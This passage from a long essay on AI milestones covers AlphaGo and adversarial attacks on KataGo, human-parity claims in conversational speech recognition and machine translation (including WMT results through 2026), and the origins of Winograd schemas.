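Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to nine, and had won two of five faster, unofficial games against AlphaGo. DeepMind's next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, was a 9-dan and had been one of the best players in the world for more than a decade. Lee studied the games against Fan and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His prediction was reasonable given how AlphaGo had played in October, but the program had five more months to improve. In Seoul, between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

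The match alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo was much stronger, because a player facing an equal opponent would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, but later results do prove it. Around the New Year of 2017, an improved version won sixty fast online games against leading professionals without a loss, and in May it beat Ke Jie 3–0. Ke had been the world's top-ranked player for two years, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

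A computer program first beat a professional Go player without a handicap in October 2015, and a program matched the best players in March 2016. Such programs were in ordinary use by 2019, with the release of KataGo, a free program that amateurs and professionals use to practise and to analyse their games.

In 1997 The New York Times wrote that a win at Go would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". But AlphaGo could only play Go, and Coulom had said two years before the match that the game had nothing to do with building a human intelligence. The win did show that a network could learn a kind of judgement that players called intuition and could not put into rules. The network could also go beyond its human examples. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game "defied centuries of conventional wisdom". Schaeffer and colleagues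 had complained in 2014 that machine learning had never really worked for programs meant to learn any game from its rules. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had extended AlphaGo's approach to other games with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

### A way to beat the programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a program that beats every professional can still fail to recognize which groups are alive, contrary to what most people assumed. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

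The attacking program's first trick was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that with a simple rule and started again. The second, more serious trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as alive and usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring.

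The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move in those games, far more than it needs to beat any human in normal play. The attacking program still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine stones, the same head start MoGo needed against a professional in 2008. Other players used the trick against several other leading programs.

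KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings, and KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) showed that the defence failed against newly trained attackers. One won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network searching 65,536 positions a move. The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender, then won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

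One possible cause was KataGo's type of network, which looks at small patches of the board and combines them, and so might struggle to follow a long ring. Tseng and colleagues built a strong program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, but an attacker still beat it in 78% of games. They now suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who exploits such rings, and so may never learn that its rule for judging groups is wrong.

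Most of the new attacks are variations on the ring, as Wu pointed out in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same experiments. An exception is the "gift" attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones and then makes it illegal for KataGo to take back what it needs. Pelrine repeated that attack by hand too, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the experiments can't show how well KataGo's current networks resist. Morse said in 2026 that KataGo's developers were still collecting positions in which it misjudges complicated questions of life and death, and training it on them.

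Without such tricks, the best human is still well behind. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. The time limits also favoured him. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Shin had five hours a game and KataGo 20 seconds a move, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not think during Shin's turns. The organisers had also toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

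Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre. In the second, Shin chose a long, memorised opening sequence that filled up a corner and left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. Shin won the quieter third game by 11.5 points. Morse was impressed, because the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its fast online games against professionals with the same handicap. The sponsors hope to hold the match every year and gradually lift the restrictions on KataGo. If Shin keeps the top ranking, there would be a series of serious matches between one leading player and one program, which the handicap games of 2008 to 2013 never produced.

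## Transcribing ordinary conversation

Progress in speech recognition seemed to stall in the 2000s, for longer than it had in Go, where programs needed a four-stone handicap to beat professionals for two years until AlphaGo won without one. Robert Fortner's blog essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) took the stall as a sign that the whole effort had failed. Fortner wrote that accuracy on conversation had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". Programs got about 80% of the words right, and people as many as 98%.

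Fortner's explanation was that programs had improved for years by drawing on more text and faster computers, but they only calculated which words were likely, without understanding them. "Recognize speech", for example, sounds almost the same as "wreck a nice beach". A program that always picks the most common wording will tend to miss the rarer words that carry the meaning. By Fortner's account, more data and computing power had stopped helping, and the funders had left. People had once expected speech recognition to lead to AI, but it now seemed to Fortner that computers would need AI before they could recognise speech.

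The essay spread through blogs. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on Coding Horror, a blog popular with programmers, repeated the 80% figure. The economics blog EconLog (2010) used the essay to argue against the idea that computers would match the brain once they had enough logic gates.

Fortner gave no date and left open whether computers faced any fundamental limit. His testable claims were that accuracy on conversation had stalled at about 80% and that the existing approach could not close the gap.

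### Counting the errors

Researchers usually report errors rather than accuracy. To calculate the word error rate, they compare a program's transcript with a careful reference transcript and count substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). They then divide the total by the number of words spoken.

Suppose somebody says "I find it hard to recognise speech" and the program writes "find it hard to wreck a nice beach". It has deleted "I", substituted "wreck" for "recognise" and "beach" for "speech", and inserted "a" and "nice". That makes five errors in seven words, an error rate of 71%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. Every word also counts equally, so losing "I" raises the rate as much as losing "speech", although only losing "speech" ruins the sentence.

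Fortner's 80% accuracy corresponds to a word error rate of roughly 20%.

### The replies in 2010

Jeff Foley worked for Nuance, the company behind the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. In a comment that kmaclean (2010) copied to a forum for open-source speech software, Foley objected that an accuracy figure means nothing unless the task is specified. Dragon transcribed one person who spoke into a close microphone and knew that a computer was listening, and its accuracy was far above 80%. It did not attempt conversation, a different task that other technologies were "still tackling". Foley defended his product well but largely conceded Fortner's point about conversation.

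Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of a company that built automated phone systems, replied in *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, published in *Speech Technology*. He argued that an imperfect recogniser could still be useful, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money to a large new project on speech and text in several languages. He added that if the field kept teaching the subject, "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method.

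Neither reply dealt with the curve, which had a serious flaw. An EconLog reader pointed out that Fortner had reproduced a line that ended in 2002 and left out another that continued to 2004 and still showed improvement. The US standards agency NIST ran the tests behind both lines. Fortner wrote that 2002 was the last year NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in 2003 and October 2004.

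Programs improved a good deal between those two tests. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most accurate system of 2003 had an error rate of 20.4%, and IBM's 2004 system 16.1% on the same recordings. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report that a joint system from the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI reached 13.5% on another test set in 2004, with 22.8% fewer errors than its predecessor a year earlier. IBM credited part of its gain to ten times as much training data, which Fortner said made no difference.

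Fortner also quoted leading researchers as admitting that nobody could collect recordings of every type of speech. Baker, Deng and colleagues made that remark in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (2009) to explain why programs should learn to generalise from a few examples. They also wrote in the article that performance "consistently improves when more relevant data are available".

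So progress had not stopped in 2001. It may well have slowed after 2004, but NIST's later tests used recordings of meetings, and no official curve for telephone conversations covers the years just before the essay.

### A new model of sound

The systems of that period had two main parts. A language model gave the probability P(w) of a sequence of words w, based on how often short runs of words occur in text. An acoustic model gave P(a|w), the probability of the recorded sound a if somebody said those words. The program looked for the words with the highest value of P(w) × P(a|w). In Fortner's example, "serve as the inspiration" is ten times as likely as "serve as the installation", so the program writes "installation" only if that word fits the sound more than ten times as well.

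To compute the second part, the program cut the recording into overlapping slices, one every hundredth of a second. For each of several thousand fragments of speech sound, it stored a few dozen bell curves of typical measurements, and it checked how well each slice matched the curves. Another statistical model, the hidden Markov model, joined the fragments into words.

In 2011 researchers at Microsoft kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network. They tested it on recorded telephone calls between strangers who had agreed to discuss a set topic. The best-known collection of such calls is Switchboard, from the 1990s, and a later one is Fisher. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reports that the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% on Fisher calls from NIST's 2003 test, and from 23.6%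 to 16.1% on Switchboard calls from the 2000 test.

| Acoustic model | Errors, Switchboard calls | Errors, Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one slice at a time | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring slices on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, after two refinements | 16.1% | 18.5% |

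A simple network did worse than the bell curves. It needed the neighbouring slices to match them, and most of the gain came from the extra layers. Both kinds of system were trained on the same 309 hours of calls and used the same language model, so the new one had no extra information about what words mean. It also roughly matched an older system that had trained on about 2,000 hours and went over each recording several times.

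By late 2012 Google and IBM had results too. Google's network had an error rate of 12.3% on spoken searches and messages, making 23% fewer errors than the company's best older system. IBM's gain on broadcast news was much smaller, with the error rate falling from 18.8% to 17.5%. Google's error rate on YouTube videos fell from 52.3% to 47.6%, still nearly one error for every two words.

These results refute the argument from the plateau, even if there was a plateau. A flat curve shows how far one method gets with the data and computers at hand, not how hard the task is, because the next method isn't on the graph. Fortner had reason to think that the old approach was running out, and his claim that it had "hit a dead end" was nearly right about the bell curves. But he mistook their limit for the limit of learning from examples, and concluded that computers would first have to understand language.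 The replacement already existed when the essay came out. In 2009, researchers at the University of Toronto began to get good results with deep networks on a small test of individual speech sounds.

Fortner was closer to right that programs needed a better grasp of language. Microsoft's researchers later cut one system's error rate on Switchboard from 8.6% to 6.6% by adding neural language models, though those models also learned by predicting words.

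### Whose error rate counts as human?

In 2016 Xuedong Huang, a speech researcher at Microsoft, noted that error rates had fallen by about 20% a year for two decades and expected computers to match people in four to five years. A commenter in a 2016 message-board thread, *With all the data & CPU power available*, called this "really terrible reasoning", arguing that the last few per cent are always the hardest, and recommended Fortner's essay. In October 2016 Huang's team announced that it had reached parity with people.

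The claim rests on the 2000 test, which consists of Switchboard calls between strangers and CallHome calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues needed a human baseline for both parts. The usual figure was 4%, but they traced it to a "personal communication" and could not find any measurement behind it. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, so the team added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One professional transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript.

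IBM's researchers thought the resulting figures looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three experienced transcribers work on the same calls and a fourth check each transcript. Before the check, the transcribers listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech.

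| Error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's margin on Switchboard is a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 of the test's roughly 21,400 words. The choice of human baseline matters much more, especially on CallHome, where it changes the human score by 4.5 points. Saon and colleagues attributed that gap to missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times on CallHome, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Xiong and colleagues suggested that professionals may skip words they aren't sure of or may be in a hurry.

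Both baselines are fair, but they measure different things. Microsoft's measures what a customer normally gets from a transcription service, and IBM's is closer to what an attentive person can hear. IBM's is also the score of the best of three people. The weakest still had a 5.6% error rate on Switchboard after checking, slightly worse than IBM's system. The result is clearer on CallHome, where even that person's unchecked first draft, with an 8.7% error rate, beat both companies' systems.

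Microsoft (2017) announced in August that its system had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. Parity on those calls dates from October 2016 or August 2017, depending on the human baseline used. Microsoft's researchers seem to have accepted part of the criticism. They retitled a later version of their paper *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and described the human figure in it as the error rate for "commercial bulk transcription".

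Switchboard also made the programs look better than they were. Of the 40 people in its test calls, 36 also speak in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and Saon and colleagues note that their models were very good at memorising voices. This contamination was mild, since the test calls themselves were not in the training data. On CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives, IBM's team still considered parity "a distant dream" in March 2017.

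### Outside the test calls

*Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, an essay responding to such claims, compares them to saying that a car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Switchboard records each side of a call on its own channel, so voices rarely overlap, and the callers hold a telephone near their mouths. Baker and colleagues warned in 2009 that programs did much worse with background noise, distant microphones, foreign accents or dialects, often even when the recording differed only slightly from the training data.

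In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues showed in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* that accuracy depended heavily on the speaker. They used systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft to transcribe interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it came from the acoustic models rather than from vocabulary or grammar. Even the rate for white speakers was more than three times the rate that Microsoft and IBM had reported on Switchboard.

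People started using automatic transcription before these problems were solved. In May 2010, the week of Fortner's essay, a reader of EconLog posted two voicemails that Google had transcribed without an obvious mistake, one from the reader's mother and one about a car that was ready to collect. By about 2020 the main video-meeting programs offered live captions. That is a reasonable date for when transcribing conversation came into ordinary use, though the captions still contained errors.

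George Saon, who led IBM's 2017 study, told Tech Brew (2025) that "every few years, someone claims that speech recognition has been solved", and that IBM did not believe it. He said this even though IBM's own model then ranked first on a public leaderboard for speech recognition. Overlapping voices, accents and background noise could still cause trouble in practice, though these problems may have lessened since the interview in July 2025.

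## Translating as well as a professional

Fortner argued in 2010 that computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made the same argument about translation fifty years earlier. Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, did some of the first research on machine translation and then turned against its main goal. Researchers called this goal fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning machine translation as good as a professional's with nobody checking it.

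*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) bases its argument on a children's story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be something to write with or a small enclosure where children play. An English reader hardly notices the choice, but a German translator has to write either "Stift" or "Laufstall". Grammar doesn't settle it, because "the ink was in the pen" has the same structure and the other meaning. The rest of the story doesn't help either, since it never mentions sizes. Readers pick the playpen because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

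Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could make that choice. He called the idea of giving the machine an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts, he argued, because they work out new ones whenever they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than ten, and nobody could write down all such facts in advance.

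Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that even for scientific and technical texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He counted himself in a small but growing minority. Oettinger (1963), a colleague who largely agreed, compared the hope of full automation to a "vigorous weed". Bar-Hillel was more optimistic about people and machines working together. A section heading in his 1960 survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, describes partly mechanised translation as commercially attainable in the near future.

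### An "AI-complete" problem

By the 2000s, people called problems like this "AI-complete", meaning that solving them would take a machine with general, human-level intelligence. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from theoretical computer science for a family of problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Mathematicians have proved those links, but nobody has proved anything similar about translation, so calling it AI-complete is an informal forecast.

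In the early 2010s, Wikipedia's main article on artificial intelligence used translation as its example of an AI-complete problem, because a machine that translated as well as a person would have to follow the author's argument, know the subject and convey what the author meant. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people often considered human-level understanding of language to be AI-complete. Neither source predicted a date, but the claim can be tested. If translation is AI-complete, no machine should match professional translators until machines can also do most of the other things people do.

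### From phrase tables to language models

The translation programs of that period contained no facts about boxes or pens. Statistics was the leading method by 2006, when Google launched its translation service, although Bar-Hillel's survey had criticised the "overestimation of statistics". A program learned from large collections of documents that people had translated, such as United Nations records. It matched sentences with their translations, then matched the words within them, and stored short runs of words in a "phrase table", with their translations and a count of how often each translation occurred.

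To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up candidate translations for each, tried them in various orders and scored the results. Half of the score came from the phrase table and half from a language model of the target language, the same word-counting kind that speech recognition used at the time.

Suppose the phrase table gives "Stift" thirty times the probability of "Laufstall" as a translation of "pen". The program will write "Laufstall" only if the language model gives the German sentence containing it more than thirty times the probability of the sentence with "Stift". The language model processes about five words at a time, so the toys in the earlier sentences have no effect on the choice. Bar-Hillel's example was a real obstacle for a program like this, which could have translated it correctly only by luck.

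In autumn 2016 Google began to replace its phrase tables with a neural network. One part of the network, the encoder, turns each word of the original sentence into a list of numbers that also depends on the words around it. The other part, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time. Before each word, it calculates which words of the original matter most at that point, a step called attention. It then uses those words and what it has written so far to give every possible next word a probability. The network learns to do this from human translations.

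With this design, "box" can affect the translation of "pen" even if the two are far apart in the sentence. Google's researchers reported an average of 60% fewer errors than with phrase tables, but they tested simple, isolated sentences. The network still translated each sentence separately.

The most recent change was to use general language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text and can process a whole document at once. A network trained on millions of stories about children, toys and furniture has had many chances to learn which things fit inside which. Bar-Hillel was probably right that good translation needs such knowledge and that nobody could write it all down, but he also assumed that a machine could not get it any other way.

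Developers can improve the results further by letting a model spend more time on each text. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its own translation several times and kept all the drafts. They then had models compare the drafts in pairs, and they selected the draft with the most votes. Dranch (2025) reports in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the older neural services Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task in that year's main evaluation.

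### Two opposite verdicts in 2018

In January 2018 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that Google Translate was shallow. One of his test passages describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". Google Translate rendered this in French as "sa voiture et sa voiture". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so "sa" can mean either "his" or "her", and the translation lost the distinction. Hofstadter's own version added "à elle" and "à lui" to show whose car was whose.

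Any translator who pictured the two cars would have noticed the problem. Hofstadter saw no reason why a machine could never translate well, but he thought it would first need ideas and experience of its own, which was still extremely far away. He has since changed his mind about AI. Nobody seems to have published a test of 2025 or 2026 systems on his passages. The closest evidence is from specialised tests in 2025, in which the leading systems still had trouble with gender in some language pairs.

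Two months after the essay, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that their neural system had matched professional translators. The team included Xuedong Huang, whose group had announced parity with humans in speech transcription in 2016.

The test used about 2,000 news sentences from the 2017 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the professionals'. The system reached parity by that definition, and it also scored significantly higher than translations by non-professionals.

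A weakness of this definition is that less precise scores make a significant difference less likely. A machine is therefore more likely to reach parity when the raters can't tell a good translation from an excellent one.

Two groups repeated the comparison within months. Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes sentence by sentence and sometimes with the whole article in front of them. The translators had no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. This makes sense because a system that handles each sentence separately may translate a name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the fourth, which someone reading one sentence at a time won't notice.

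Antonio Toral and colleagues found that professional translators saw a bigger gap between human and machine translations than other raters did. They also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had originally been written in English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate. The human translations were clearly better on the sentences that Chinese journalists had written.

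*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) combined these criticisms and concluded that the parity result came from weaknesses in the test's design. It also found that the professionals' translations contained significantly fewer errors. Microsoft's result still showed that, two years after the switch from phrase tables, bilingual people who weren't translators could no longer tell machine translations from professional ones when judging one sentence at a time.

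The 2019 WMT results appeared to show machines matching or beating human translators on news from English to German, English to Russian and German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) tested all three again using the critics' method, with more context and more proficient raters. The claims for English to Russian and German to English failed, but the claim of parity from English to German held up.

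That result counts against the claim that translation is AI-complete, because the 2019 systems could only translate and were nowhere near general intelligence. It is also a fair test of Bar-Hillel's forecast, even if news is easier to translate than a novel or a poem, because the forecast explicitly covered scientific and technical material, which is hardly more demanding in style than a newspaper.

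### The WMT results since 2024

WMT's organisers have since adopted most of the critics' advice. They use texts originally written in the source language, present them as whole documents and recruit professional translators or other experienced bilinguals for most of the rating. The raters mark each error as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100.

In 2024 the human translation was in the top group for seven of eleven language pairs, according to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The best translations from English to Spanish were nearly flawless. For 2025 the organisers used a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and video clips. As Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation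 Shared Task*, report, the human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen pairs. The languages and texts changed between the two years, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress. These are some of the 2025 scores:

| Translation | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
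| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as high as the human translation or higher in ten of the fifteen language pairs. As with transcription, the result depends heavily on the human baseline. Professionals translated the texts, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that nobody edited their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would require. The human translation into Russian scored below nine systems, which reflects the quality of that translation as much as the ability of the machines.

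Some of these comparisons are also much more reliable than others. When several raters scored the same Icelandic passages, the correlation between their scores was 0.69, so the ten-point human lead there is probably real. For Chinese the correlation was only 0.23, and one person rated all the Czech-to-German translations.

A researcher rechecked the Serbian results for 40 documents, marking unusually natural passages as well as errors. Gemini still did better overall than the human translator, but the human's translations had slightly more of the natural phrasing, at about 4.2% of the words compared with 3.5%.

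Fiction received the highest scores of any type of text, even though it is the usual example of what machines can't translate. The best system from English to Chinese scored 98.3 on fiction and 83.7 on speech. Speech was the hardest type, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select hard ones. Scoring translations by marking their errors also favours machines, because a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. The 2025 scores show that systems can translate simple fiction accurately, but not how well they would translate a difficult literary novel.

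### Languages with little text

The 2025 test can't show how far machines were behind human translators in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini had the best score, 9.8 out of 100, and many systems wrote Swahili instead, but the human translation scored only 9.6 and the raters hardly agreed with one another. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote the formal standard language instead of the dialect. GPT-4.1 came within two points of the human translation, while the system in tenth place scored 29. Little training data doesn't always lead to poor translations. Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, was one of the two languages with the least data, and Gemini scored 94.9 to the human translator's 92.6.

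Newer models appear to do much better on lower-resource languages. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, includes a test of translation between English and 64 of these languages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 93.8, compared with 79.4 for Microsoft's translation service. The test sentences have been public since 2022, so the models may have scored higher because they had seen them in training. On the new WMT texts from 2026, the two models scored about 89 and Microsoft's service 67.

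Other language models gave those scores, and automatic scoring has gone badly wrong before. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one. Human raters ranked it considerably lower, possibly because its developers had trained it to score well on similar programs. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used scoring programs to pick the best of many translations for each document in the 2026 test. For 54 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the chosen translation was in the wrong language, and 51 of those were in Russian.

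Human raters have become an unreliable standard too, because even trained readers struggle to rank translations when most of them are good. *Hy-MT3* describes a trial in which ten annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Experts then revised and averaged the scores to decide which of two translations was better, and the annotators' own choices matched the result only 54.7% of the time.

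### Human translators in the 2026 test

By 2026 it had become harder to say what counted as a human translation. WMT (2026) encouraged translators to prepare the reference versions by correcting machine output, and ten language pairs had no human version. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rank all the entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in all six pairs that included them, while translations that people had written from scratch came about thirteenth on average.

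Kim and colleagues say the corrected versions may simply be more polished, or the model may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output tends to. They ranked the from-scratch Icelandic translation eighth, a year after human raters had put the human version first by ten points. Systems improved in between, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge was also biased.

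Bar-Hillel's kind of mistake hasn't disappeared either. Kim and colleagues examined a Czech article about a historic workshop that made metal files. In the German translation, the workshop becomes a brush factory, and the tradition of file-making later becomes a tradition of pilgrims. A reader who kept the article's subject in mind would have caught both errors. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere, another developer, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved", but found the 2026 test much harder.

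Microsoft's system of March 2018 can reasonably be considered the first demonstration of parity with professional translators, since bilingual raters judged its translations of single sentences to be as good as theirs. The date of parity varied by language pair. Systems reached it in 2019 for news from English to German, and by 2025 for about ten of the fifteen pairs that WMT tested against a human translation, but Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese still fell short.

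Whether machine translation is good enough for ordinary use depends on what the reader needs. By 2018, Hassan and colleagues noted, millions of people already relied on it to get the gist of a text. No date can be given yet for translation that has to be right without anyone checking it. Tencent examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. Its new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%. WMT now produces many of its reference translations by having a machine do part of the work and a person do the rest, the method Bar-Hillel expected to succeed soon after 1960.

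## Winograd schemas: working out what a pronoun refers to

Translating Bar-Hillel's story requires knowing that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Winograd schemas are a scored test of this kind of knowledge. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" means the trophy if the word is "large" and the suitcase if the word is "small".

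Winograd schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 book *Understanding Natural Language* includes a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, Winograd noted that a French translator would have to decide which group "they" refers to, because French has a masculine and a feminine "they".

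Hector Levesque turned the example into a general design. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six rules:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
3. Changing the word reverses the answer.
4. The meanings of the words alone must not settle the matter. If women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, "they" can't be the pills, so that pair is not allowed.
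5. Words that often occur together must not settle it either. A racecar that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast breaks this rule, so Levesque replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.
6. Both sentences must sound natural and be easy to understand, ideally so easy that readers don't notice the ambiguity.

Because the sentences come in twins, simple rules do no better than chance. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will get one twin right and the other wrong. The test uses one twin from each pair, chosen at random, so the program will score 50% on average. The same is true of any rule that doesn't depend on the changed word.

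### An alternative to Turing's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), objected that this rewards deception. A machine has no height or parents, so it has to make them up when the judge asks. It is also easy to dodge questions in conversation. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on a short version of Turing's test, the winning programs filled their five minutes with jokes and stock phrases. Two judges might also disagree about the same transcript, even a long one.

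A Winograd schema has two possible answers, so a program can't change the subject and anyone can mark the result. Levesque and colleagues thought that fifty questions would be enough to rule out luck and would take a person about 25 minutes. They rejected CAPTCHAs as too narrow. They wrote that a program that had learned from an enormous collection of distorted digits might read them as well as people do without thinking in any broader sense, and critics later made much the same objection to Winograd schemas.

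Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was almost certainly thinking "in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people. They expected success to come from programs with written-down knowledge about space, time, emotions and so on, but wrote "so be it" if statistics worked better.

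### The 2016 contest

Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and writing about three an hour. Many ideas failed because they followed one rule but broke another. Davis tried a pair about Tom's books, which were full of mistakes, where "them" meant the mistakes if they were "foolish" and the books if they were "worthless". But "foolish" describes "mistakes" much more often than "books", so word association was enough to find the answer. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

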